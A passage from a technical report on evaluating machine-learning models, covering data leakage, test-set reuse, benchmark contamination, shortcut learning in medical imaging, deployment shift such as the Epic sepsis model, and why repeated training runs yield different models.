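Researchers now know that data from one patient can end up in both the training and test sets, but many papers still don't give readers enough information to rule this out. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a systematic review from August 2026, covers 16 publications on dental X-rays, of which four confirmed that they had split the data by patient. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a systematic review from the same month, found that studies using slices or patches of scans seldom reported whether they had kept each person's data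 in only one set.

### Tuning against the test set

A test set also stops being independent if developers use it too often to choose between models. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 90%, and a developer tests each one on the same 1,000 pictures. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000), or 0.95 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the 20 will average about 91.8%, but the model that earned it will still average 90% on new pictures. With 10,000 test pictures, the gap shrinks from about 1.8 points to about 0.6.

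*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measures such effects across 2,047 data sets. Choosing between model configurations by their test scores inflated the AUC by 0.040, and picking the best random seed inflated it by 0.045. Using the test data to decide when to stop training inflated it by only 0.008.

Researchers had tuned image classifiers against the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took pictures from the original sources and copied the original selection and labelling procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

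To explain the drop, they split it into three parts. Let L_S be a model's error on the old test set and L_S′ its error on the new one, and let L_D and L_D′ be its true risks on the distributions behind them. Then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the old test set, the second is the difference in difficulty between the two distributions, and the third is the sampling error of the new set. With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, the sampling error is at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence, so it can't account for an 11-point drop.

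Later models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than earlier ones, although they came after more rounds of tuning and should have lost more if tuning had caused the drop. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 more points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The researchers could also recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by selecting only the easiest of their candidate pictures. They conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* cites the same drop as evidence of test-set reuse, but the rankings and slopes are evidence against that explanation. They don't rule out a tuning effect of equal size in every model, though it is hard to see why a network from 2012 and one from 2018 would be affected equally.

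This result is reassuring for people who use benchmarks to choose between models. But an authority needs the error rate itself, which changed by more than ten points even though the researchers were trying to reproduce the same test.

### Tests that end up in the training data

The models in the ImageNet comparison were mostly trained on the same known data set. Language models learn from text and code gathered across the internet, which may include published test problems and their solutions. Including this test material in the training data is called **benchmark contamination**, a form of leakage that a developer can cause without splitting a data set.

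SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the existing code, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, each of the three reproduced the original human repair or specific details of the problem text word for word.

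Such knowledge can raise a score because some hidden tests require details that the problem description leaves out. In one case, the tests required a parameter with a particular name. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that this parameter existed and inferred that the tests would probably check for it.

GPT-5 had the solutions while it was generating the questions, so the questions might have revealed them. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. The audit doesn't estimate how much of any model's score comes from memory. It also found faults that lower scores. Of 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rates it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.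 OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in July 2026 it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

Tuning apparently did not change how models ranked on ImageNet, but contamination can change rankings, because one model may have been trained on much more of the test data than another. A runway detector's results could also be contaminated if its developers start from a network pretrained on internet photographs, some of which show the airports in their test set.

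### Shortcuts that work in both sets

A **shortcut** is a feature that predicts the right answer in the collected data for reasons unrelated to the task. If the training and test pictures come from the same source, the shortcut works equally well on both, so there is no gap between the model's training and test errors. The model has still overfitted, because it relies on a feature that doesn't predict the answer in new data from elsewhere.

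Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Indiana. The researchers split the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays so that no patient appeared in both the training and test data. They trained a network on X-rays from both hospitals and used the Indiana X-rays only for testing.

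| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Network, new patients from Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Network, new patients from Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| Network, new patients from NIH only | 0.733 |
| Network, patients in Indiana | 0.815 |
| Ranking by hospital alone, Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.861 |

The network did much better on the two hospitals' pooled data than on either hospital's data alone. In the pooled data, many of the comparisons behind the AUC are between a sick patient at Mount Sinai and a healthy one at NIH, and knowing the hospital is usually enough to get those right. A rule based only on the hospital reached an AUC of 0.861. A separate network could identify the hospital from the X-ray in more than 99.9% of cases.

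The researchers then tested this explanation. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients in which 5% had pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the AUC on new patients from those hospitals rose and the AUC in Indiana fell. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the AUC of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

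The first COVID-19 detectors were trained on even worse data. Their developers often took all X-rays of infected patients from one source and all the others from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. It did well on held-back X-rays from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models showed the same drop. According to Physics World, the team audited hundreds of models, partly because randomness in training can produce a range of different models from the same training procedure.

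To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues mapped which parts of each X-ray affected the output most. The maps often highlighted the small letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The researchers then swapped these markers between one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive X-ray and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds far less. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top edge of the image also raised the odds.

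Testing at another hospital is therefore valuable, but it can miss a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient position carried over between their data sets, and that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both. They conclude that only a minority of the detector's performance came from real signs of disease. A runway detector could have a similar problem if every picture with a runway were taken during descent and every picture without one at cruising height. The network could learn to recognise low altitude instead of runways, and a test at a new airport would not reveal this if the pictures were collected in the same way.

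### Test conditions that differ from use

A model can also fail without any shortcut, simply because the mix of cases changes. If r(c) is its error rate under condition *c* and p(c) is the share of cases with that condition, its overall error rate is

R = Σ p(c) · r(c).

Suppose a runway detector fails on 2% of pictures in ordinary light and 20% in low sun. If 5% of the test pictures have low sun, the measured error rate is 2.9%. If 30% of the pictures in actual use have low sun, the same model's error rate is 7.4%. Developers can correct for this difference if they know both shares and have measured each r(c), but they can't correct for a condition that the test set lacks.

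The Epic Sepsis Model had a larger problem of this sort. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, whereas the developer had reported figures of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and still raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

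Part of the discrepancy comes from what the developer counted as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis using billing codes, which are imprecise and of little use to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so this input improves the model's score on past records but adds little to what they know.

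Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals adjust to their own past records before use. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it during 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, a real improvement on the old version's 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. The developer's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were about right this time.

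Performance still depended on the hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site would have to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, and only 13% to 26% of flagged visits would involve sepsis. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because these patients fell ill within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, so the reported AUC does not cover them. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

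Conditions can also change within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions* (Shenouda, Whitney et al., 2024) found that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer.

### What a sound test set requires

Developers should split the data by the largest unit whose examples resemble each other, such as the patient, the flight or the site. The right unit depends on the claim they want to make. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* distinguishes tasks with new subjects, where no test subject may appear in training, from tasks of recognising known subjects, where the test must use new recordings of them. By the same logic, developers can test a runway system meant for ten listed airports on new flights to those ten. If they want approval for any airport within the ODD, they need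 to test on airports absent from training, where the runway network did far worse.

Developers have to split the data into training and test sets before any other processing. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review from September 2026, advises keeping all altered copies of a picture in the same set and calculating scaling factors and similar quantities from the training data alone. Developers should also keep the records of patient, flight, camera and date, because nobody can check the split later without them.

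Grouped data contain less evidence than the number of pictures suggests. If a test set has *n* frames, with *m* from each approach, and ρ is the correlation between errors on frames of the same approach, it is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames when the aim is to estimate an error rate. With 2,000 frames from 20 approaches and ρ = 0.5, that comes to about 40. *PathoSafe* makes a related point about blood samples, where many cells come from one slide: this clustering breaks the independence assumption behind the statistical guarantees that a later part of this report covers.

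The final test set must stay sealed until the developers have frozen the model. Ideally, a separate team holds it and records every use, because every change prompted by a test result makes the next score less trustworthy. Constantly re-splitting the data is worse, as an engineer in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* noted, because eventually no untouched data remain. For tests that might reach the internet, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, unique marker texts that let developers filter the test out of their training data. It also favours tests that experts write privately.

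The test set must cover the whole ODD, with enough independent flights in each important condition to report a separate error rate for it. Developers should include different cameras, seasons and airports in combinations where likely shortcuts fail, such as runways photographed from cruising height and empty fields photographed during descent. They can also alter a suspected shortcut directly, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. Where flying is too dangerous, developers must simulate the pictures and need separate evidence that errors on simulated pictures match errors on real ones.

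## Why does repeating the same training give a different model?

Results from a sound test set apply only to the model tested. Repeating the same training produces a different model, which needs its own test. The models differ because the training procedure deliberately makes some choices at random and because the computer introduces small differences while running it. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) call the deliberate random choices algorithmic factors and the sources of computer-introduced differences implementation-level factors.

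### Random choices in the recipe

Training starts from random weights so that units in the same layer can learn different things. If two units in a layer began with the same incoming and outgoing weights, every training step would change them in the same way, and they would remain copies of each other. The random starting weights also influence which of many possible solutions training reaches.

The program then shuffles the pictures, usually before every epoch (one pass through the training set), and adjusts the weights after each small batch. A batch that happens to contain mostly Swiss approaches moves the weights in a different direction from one full of Florida approaches, and each later step starts from the weights the earlier steps produced. Augmentation's random changes to the pictures also differ from run to run. Many networks use **dropout**, which sets a random part of the network's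 internal values to zero at each step so that the network can't depend too heavily on a few of them.

Shuffling, augmentation and dropout all help against overfitting. A developer who removed them to make training more predictable would probably get a worse model.

Fixing the seed makes all these choices repeat, but in practice a program has to set it in several places. Pham and colleagues had to set four seeds: two in the programming language Python, one in its numerical library and one in TensorFlow, the machine-learning library they used.

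### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually train networks in single precision, which stores about seven significant decimal digits. Around 100 million, the numbers that this format can represent are 8 apart. It can store 100,000,000 exactly but has no way to store 100,000,001, so the computer rounds that back to 100,000,000. The same three numbers therefore have two different sums:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

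(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The computer rounded correctly both times. The numbers in a training run are usually closer together in size, so rounding in a single addition changes the result by less than one part in ten million, but every training step involves a great many additions.

Training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once. When several calculations have to add their results to the same place in memory, the hardware does the additions one at a time, in an order that can vary between runs. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation.

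The software libraries add two more sources of variation. Several processes may prepare the pictures in parallel, and if one finishes early, its pictures reach the network earlier than they should in the order set by the seed. Libraries also time several methods for the same calculation at the start of a run and keep the fastest. Because the timings fluctuate, two runs may use methods that round differently.

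The type of processor also affects how much repeated runs differ. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, trained the same network on several processors with all seeds fixed. The runs diverged most on the GPU with the most parallel cores, which suggests that parallelism drives this kind of noise, though they compared only a few GPU models. Runs on Google's TPU, which executes its operations in a fixed order, all reached the same accuracy.

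Even on the TPU, the order of the data affects rounding. Zhuang and colleagues trained ten small networks there, changing only the order of the 50,000 training pictures. In one version, they put all the pictures into a single batch, so each step used the average over the whole set. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the ten networks would have been identical in exact arithmetic, but they disagreed on some of the test pictures.

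### How a difference of one bit grows

A rounding error in the seventh digit can matter in training because each step starts from the result of the last one, which can amplify the error. Most other computer programs also round constantly, but nobody notices the effect.

Take a model with a single weight *w*. A training step is

w_{t+1} = w_t − η · g(w_t),

where g is the slope of the error at the current weight and η is the step size. Suppose a second run differs from the first by a tiny amount δ_t. After one more step, the difference is approximately

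δ_{t+1} ≈ (1 − η · c) · δ_t,

where c is the curvature of the error at that point. If the error curve is shaped like a bowl, c is positive, and with a moderate step size the factor in brackets is less than 1, so the two runs draw closer together. On top of a ridge, c is negative and the factor is greater than 1. The runs then move apart, like two balls released on either side of the crest. The factor doesn't have to be large. If a difference grew by 20% at each step, it would be more than 50 million times as large after 98 steps.

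A linear classifier's error, plotted against its weights, is bowl-shaped. Summers and Dinneen trained a set of these classifiers that differed in a single bit of one initial weight, and they all made the same predictions on the test set. When Summers and Dinneen added one hidden layer, which gives the error surface ridges as well as bowls, the trained models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points.

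They then did the same with a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. In one case they changed a weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313 and kept everything else in the two runs identical. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch (about 98 steps), 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training they were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

Models with similar accuracy can still give different answers. The **disagreement rate** is the share of inputs on which two trained models give different outputs. Summers and Dinneen measured it for each source of randomness, with 100 runs per source, while holding the other sources fixed.

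| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7 |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6 |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7 |
| Rounding in the GPU library | 0.22 | 10.5 |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7 |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6 |

The rows are nearly the same, so changing the last bit of one weight has about as much effect as drawing all the weights again at random. This is probably because any difference, however small, grows until the two runs are as far apart as two unrelated runs. The same pattern appeared in a small language model and, with 20 runs per row, on ImageNet. The exception was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which the models were about 99% accurate. A one-bit change there produced a disagreement rate of 0.30%, compared with 0.56% for all sources of randomness combined.

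Differences between runs also grow when they begin after the unsettled first phase of training. When Summers and Dinneen kept the runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let them differ, the final accuracies varied almost as much as when the runs differed from the start.

This explains why the effects of the sources do not sum, and why removing one source makes so little difference. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, Zhuang and colleagues found a disagreement rate of 14.89% from the algorithmic factors alone and 14.68% from the implementation alone. Both together gave about the same or slightly more. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, rely on this in a study of 18,600 training runs, where they vary only the seed as a proxy for the other sources.

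The design of the network affects how much the results vary between training runs. Zhuang and colleagues added batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the values inside a network, to a small image classifier. The standard deviation of its accuracy across runs fell from 0.86 to 0.30 percentage points.

### Failed runs and ordinary variation

In the most quoted result on this subject, Pham and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, 16 times with the same data and settings. The accuracies ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%.

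That range includes four failed runs out of 16. They hardly improved after the start and ended at accuracies of 8.6%, 9.9%, 10.6% and 19.7%, where guessing gives about 10%. Pham and colleagues attribute this to unlucky initial weights. An assessor can conclude from such a failure that the training recipe is unreliable, but the failed model is very unlikely to reach a product, because a developer would notice the problem in any test and discard the model.

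Ordinary variation means the differences among the runs that worked. For five of the six networks, the table gives the gap between the best and worst of 16 runs, using the combination of software versions that produced the largest gap for that network.

| Network | Weights | Gap, nothing fixed (points) | Gap, seeds fixed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 (digits) | 7,206 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| LeNet5 (digits) | 107,786 | 90.4 | 1.2 |
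| ResNet38 (photographs, 10 classes) | 565,386 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet56 (photographs, 10 classes) | 857,706 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| WideResNet (photographs, 100 classes) | 36.5 million | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Pham and colleagues report a 10.8-point spread in LeNet1's accuracy after excluding failed runs, but that spread probably includes a failure too. In one run, the network got practically every example of one digit wrong. One digit makes up about a tenth of the test, which roughly matches the spread. This partial failure is more worrying than a total one because a model with 88% accuracy looks mediocre rather than broken, and someone has to check the results for each digit to find the problem.

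For the three larger networks, the gap is 2 to 3 points whether or not the seeds are fixed, and the differences between the two columns are not statistically significant. Fixing the seeds helped the small digit networks a great deal because it gave every run the same starting weights. In the larger networks, rounding and timing alone produced as much spread as all the sources of randomness together. Part of that spread may be due to chance, since the test had only 2,500 pictures.

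Pham and colleagues surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners, and 83.8% did not know or were not sure that runs with the same seeds can give different results. Of 225 research papers that trained and evaluated networks, only about a fifth repeated their runs to measure the variation. Awareness has probably improved since 2020.

### What deterministic training costs

To repeat a run exactly, a developer has to control every source of randomness in the list. In the steps Pham and colleagues describe, the program sets all the seeds, loads the pictures with a single process, and restricts the library to methods that always add in the same order. Some operations have no such method on a GPU and have to run on one thread of an ordinary processor. Running the entire training on one thread would make it fully repeatable, but many networks would then take months or years to train.

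Deterministic training is usually slower. Zhuang and colleagues report an overhead of up to 746%. This figure is the deterministic training time as a percentage of the normal time, so training took 7.46 times as long. It comes from an extreme case, a test network with unusually large filters (the small grids of weights that a network slides across a picture) on the oldest GPU in the study. The table gives deterministic training time as a multiple of normal time.

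| GPU | Ten standard networks | Test network with 7-by-7 filters |
|---|---|---|
| P100 (oldest) | 1.01 to 2.11 | 7.46 |
| V100 | 1.01 to 1.85 | 2.41 |
| T4 | 1.01 to 1.96 | 1.96 |

For a standard network, deterministic training took between one and about two times as long as ordinary training. Summers and Dinneen reported a slowdown of around 15% for their own setup. Training slows because the library can no longer pick the fastest method for each operation. Neither paper tested training spread over many machines, which is how developers train the largest models.

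The more recent figures concern the use of finished language models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) recounts work from September 2025 by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. A server that runs a language model handles many users' requests in one batch, and how it splits up its sums depends on the number of requests. The same question can therefore get a different answer when the server is busy. The company wrote routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, one model gave identical results in 1,000 runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. A frozen runway network that always processes one frame at a time avoids this problem because its batch size never changes.

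### Is exact repetition a solved problem?

Hatta concludes from such work that bit-for-bit reproducibility of large models is a "tractable engineering problem". He also cites the US Software Engineering Institute, which has called the irreproducibility of machine learning a myth because careful control of seeds and parallel processing reduces the difficulties to ordinary engineering problems.

One approach to making training repeatable borrows from **record and replay**, a way of debugging parallel programs. The computer logs the unpredictable events of one run, such as which process reached a piece of memory first, and makes them happen the same way in the next. Complete logs take a lot of computing resources, so some tools record only part of a run. The survey *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) describes one that logs a subset of events and then searches for an execution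 with the same output. Another stores a rough sketch of the run and reproduced most bugs within ten attempts.

Training has to be replayed exactly, not approximately as in debugging, because one wrong bit leads to a different model. Chen and colleagues, whose work Hatta summarises, therefore recorded and replayed the random choices made in software. They also looked for operations whose results vary on the hardware and patched them. This let them reproduce six open-source models and one commercial model exactly.

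Training that is repeatable on one computer may give a different model on another. Hatta reports that the developers of PyTorch, one of the most widely used machine-learning libraries, say a run can be repeatable on a given platform and software release. They don't promise identical results on another type of GPU, on an ordinary processor or with another version of the library. This matters for long-lived products such as aircraft, which can stay in service for decades, far longer than manufacturers sell any one GPU. A developer who wants to be able to rebuild a model in fifteen years would have to preserve the computers and software along with the data.

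Warden (2022), who worked on TensorFlow in its early days, points out in *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks* that every calculation in a training run can change the end result. Controlling all but one source of variation therefore does almost nothing to make training repeatable.

When developers can't repeat training exactly, Hatta proposes that they state a numerical tolerance and a statistical test. A tolerance on the weights looks hard to justify, because small differences grow so fast that a rebuilt model either matches the original bit for bit or differs from it about as much as a model trained with a new seed. A tolerance on behaviour would make more sense, but developers would then have to say how much disagreement between the two models is acceptable.

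Repeating a training run exactly is mostly a question of cost and discipline for a network of a few million weights on one machine, so it is fair to call that problem solved. It is still open for the largest models. Hatta himself writes that full reproducibility of a trillion-parameter model would not be a meaningful obligation for most developers at 2026 prices.

### Repeatable, but still sensitive to the seed

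Exact repetition helps developers trace faults and lets outsiders check where a model came from, so regulators have reasons to ask for it. But it doesn't address the concern raised by variation between training runs.

As at the beginning of this report, h_s = A(D, s) is the model trained on data D with seed s. Training is *repeatable* if the same D and s always give the same weights. It is *insensitive* to the seed if changing s hardly changes the behaviour of h_s. A recipe can be perfectly repeatable and still very sensitive, in which case rerunning it with the same seed reproduces the model exactly, but a new seed can give a model that behaves very differently.

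*Learning to be Reproducible* (Ahmed, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about seeds, which the experiments described above already demonstrate. Summers and Dinneen varied only the initial weights, fixing all the other seeds and switching off the random rounding in the GPU library. Each of the 100 runs was repeatable, but any two of the models still gave different answers on 10.7% of the test pictures. Zhuang and colleagues argue that deterministic tools are critical for AI safety, yet their own networks diverged across seeds just as much with deterministic tools as without them.

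A recorded seed also stops being useful once anything else in the training changes. Suppose the runway developers correct one wrong annotation and retrain with the seed that worked well before. The correction changes the first training step that uses that picture, and the difference grows over later steps. If changing a single bit is enough to produce an unrelated model, correcting a label should be too, and the good result with the old seed is then no evidence about the new model.

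### Training for lower sensitivity

Ahmed and colleagues try to reduce the sensitivity itself by changing the error that training minimises. Their formula has three terms:

L = CE + λ_s · |CE − CE_prev| + λ_v · V.

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers. The second term penalises any jump in that error from one epoch to the next. In practice, this makes the training steps slightly smaller while the error is falling and larger when it rises. V measures how much the network's output for a class varies among pictures of that class in the same batch, so the third term pulls those outputs together. The two λ values set the strength of the penalties, and a search program tunes them separately for each network and data set.

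They trained each network with 20 seeds and compared the standard deviation of accuracy with and without the two extra terms.

| Network and data | Usual error (points) | With extra terms (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| ShuffleNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
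| ShuffleNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The spread fell in all six cases, by between 12% and 77% according to the researchers' own calculations, and average accuracy barely changed. In other experiments, the spread increased for ResNet-32, a larger network that overfitted its data, and one of three models used to forecast the temperature of electrical transformers became less consistent at two of the three time horizons.

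Even the good results are provisional. A standard deviation from 20 runs is uncertain by about 16%, so the smallest improvements may be due to chance. In another comparison, which used random groups of 15 ResNet-14 models on CIFAR-10, the spread of accuracy fell only from 0.207 to 0.189. The image experiments also had no validation set, and the search program used test accuracy to choose the λ values, so part of the improvement may come from tuning against the test set. The researchers also did not measure the disagreement rate, which can be high even when accuracies are nearly equal.

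Averaging several networks has better support. Summers and Dinneen found that the disagreement rate fell from 10.7% between single networks to 4.6% between averages of four and 2.0% between averages of twenty. They also tested a version that gets five networks from a single training run, by raising and lowering the step size five times and saving the weights at the end of each cycle. Averages of those five networks disagreed on 6.1% of pictures. This takes no more computation than usual in training, but all five networks have to run on every frame in service, which is a serious problem if the software has only 5 milliseconds per image.

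## How much do models from repeated training differ, and when is the difference dangerous?

Two training runs whose starting points differ by one bit produce models about as different as those from two unrelated runs. This difference may be harmless if both models perform equally well wherever performance matters. To check this, an assessor has to decide what to compare, because models that look the same on one measure can differ greatly on another.

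### Three measures of difference

The most common measure is the **spread of accuracy**. A developer trains several models with different seeds, tests them all on the same data and calculates the standard deviation of their accuracies. Many papers instead report the range from the worst run to the best. The range grows with the number of runs, so ranges from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 10 runs are about 3 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of 10,000 are about 7.7 apart.

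The disagreement rate compares two models input by input:

D = Pr[ h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) ], with x drawn from P.

Accuracy only limits D loosely. If the two models have error rates e₁ and e₂, then D lies between |e₁ − e₂| and e₁ + e₂. For example, two models that are each right on 99% of 10,000 pictures make 100 errors each. If they make the same errors on the same 100 pictures, D is 0%. If they make errors on entirely different pictures, they disagree on 200, and D is 2%.

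The last measure is the spread of a safety property, which can be any number other than overall accuracy that matters for safety. For the runway system, the property might be the share of low-sun approaches on which the outline is too far off. A developer measures this property for each model and takes the standard deviation across seeds.

A theorem gives some idea of where D usually falls. If the runs of a training recipe are calibrated as a group, their disagreement rate equals their average error rate. Calibrated means, for example, that if 30% of runs call each picture in some group a cat, then 30% of those pictures are cats. Yiding Jiang and co-workers first proved the theorem, and *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) gives a shorter proof. If q_c is the share of runs that answer c on a given input, two independent runs disagree on that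 input with probability Σ q_c(1 − q_c). When the runs are calibrated, the right answer is c with probability q_c, and a run misses it with probability 1 − q_c, so the expected error is also Σ q_c(1 − q_c).

Summers and Dinneen's results on CIFAR-10 fit this rule well, with an error rate of about 10% and a disagreement rate of 10.7%. On handwritten digits, their models had an error rate of about 1% but disagreed on only 0.56% of pictures, so the rule is approximate.

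The theorem implies that retraining a model for a yes-or-no task replaces about half of its errors with new ones. If two models each have a 1% error rate on 10,000 pictures, each makes 100 errors. If they also disagree on 1% of the pictures, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 100, so they share 50 errors and each makes 50 that the other doesn't. The test score stays the same after retraining, but what operators have learned about where the system fails is partly out of date.

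The disagreement rate counts only changed decisions. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the scores from which a network derives its decisions. It pools a model's scores over the test set and calculates what share of them one would have to discard before the model looks like the average of many runs. This measure can detect a change in confidence that leaves every decision the same. But because it pools the scores, it can miss the difference between two models that give the same set of scores to different pictures.

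### How far accuracy spreads

The largest early scan of random seeds is Picard's *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021). He trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run, and then trained it for twice as long with 500 seeds. For ImageNet he had enough compute for only 50 seeds per network, and he started every run from a pretrained network.

| Training | Runs | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
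|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 89.01 | 90.83 |
| CIFAR-10, long | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | 90.14 | 91.41 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 50 | 75.48 | 0.10 | 75.25 | 75.69 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 50 | 76.83 | 0.11 | 76.63 | 77.09 |

Picard was mainly worried about research practice. The best and worst of his 10,000 seeds were 1.82 points apart, a gap he says computer vision researchers would consider a significant improvement. A research community that submits more than 10,000 papers a year, each after much trial and error, may be searching for lucky seeds without knowing it.

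For an assessor, the same figures are fairly reassuring. None of the 10,000 runs failed. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.23 points would spread that many runs over about 1.8 points, so the extreme seeds that Picard calls "black swans" are to be expected. He acknowledges that his networks were only about as accurate as the best of 2016. He also thinks the ImageNet figures understate the variation, because all runs of a network began with the same weights except in the last layer.

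Coakley and Gundersen studied more kinds of model. They trained each of 186 combinations of network, data and settings with 100 seeds, and examined the shape and width of the resulting distributions. Image classifiers mostly stayed close to a bell curve. Forecasting models, which predict quantities such as traffic or the temperature of an electrical transformer, often didn't. The researchers counted a run as an outlier if it lay outside the quartiles by more than 1.5 times the distance between them. A bell curve would produce about 0.35 bad outliers per 100 runs. Image classifiers trained from scratch averaged 1.0 per 100 runs, and forecasting models averaged 2.83.

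NLinear, the simplest forecasting model, has such a tail. On one data set its average error was 0.428 with a standard deviation of only 0.006, but its best and worst runs were 0.061 apart. That is almost ten standard deviations, compared with the five or so expected for 100 runs if the errors followed a bell curve. Someone who trained NLinear three or four times would probably see nearly identical results and conclude that the seed didn't matter. More generally, if one run in 20 comes out badly, there is a 60% chance that none of ten runs will.

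Coakley and Gundersen found no simple way to predict which training recipes vary most. Larger models did not consistently vary less. Among image classifiers, average accuracy had no significant correlation with the range between seeds, and among forecasting models the correlation was moderate. Longer training greatly reduced the range for some networks. For a 20-layer image classifier, it fell from 11 points after 10 epochs to 1.2 after 200. But for a forecasting model called Autoformer, average error rose from 0.46 after one epoch to 0.51 after ten, and the range tripled. Stopping early would have limited both the overfitting and the sensitivity to the seed.

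### The case that most of this variation is harmless

A model can score above average on a test set because it is a better model, or because it happened to be right on those particular images. Picard thought some seeds were intrinsically better than others. Jordan tested this on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 runs at each of several training lengths.

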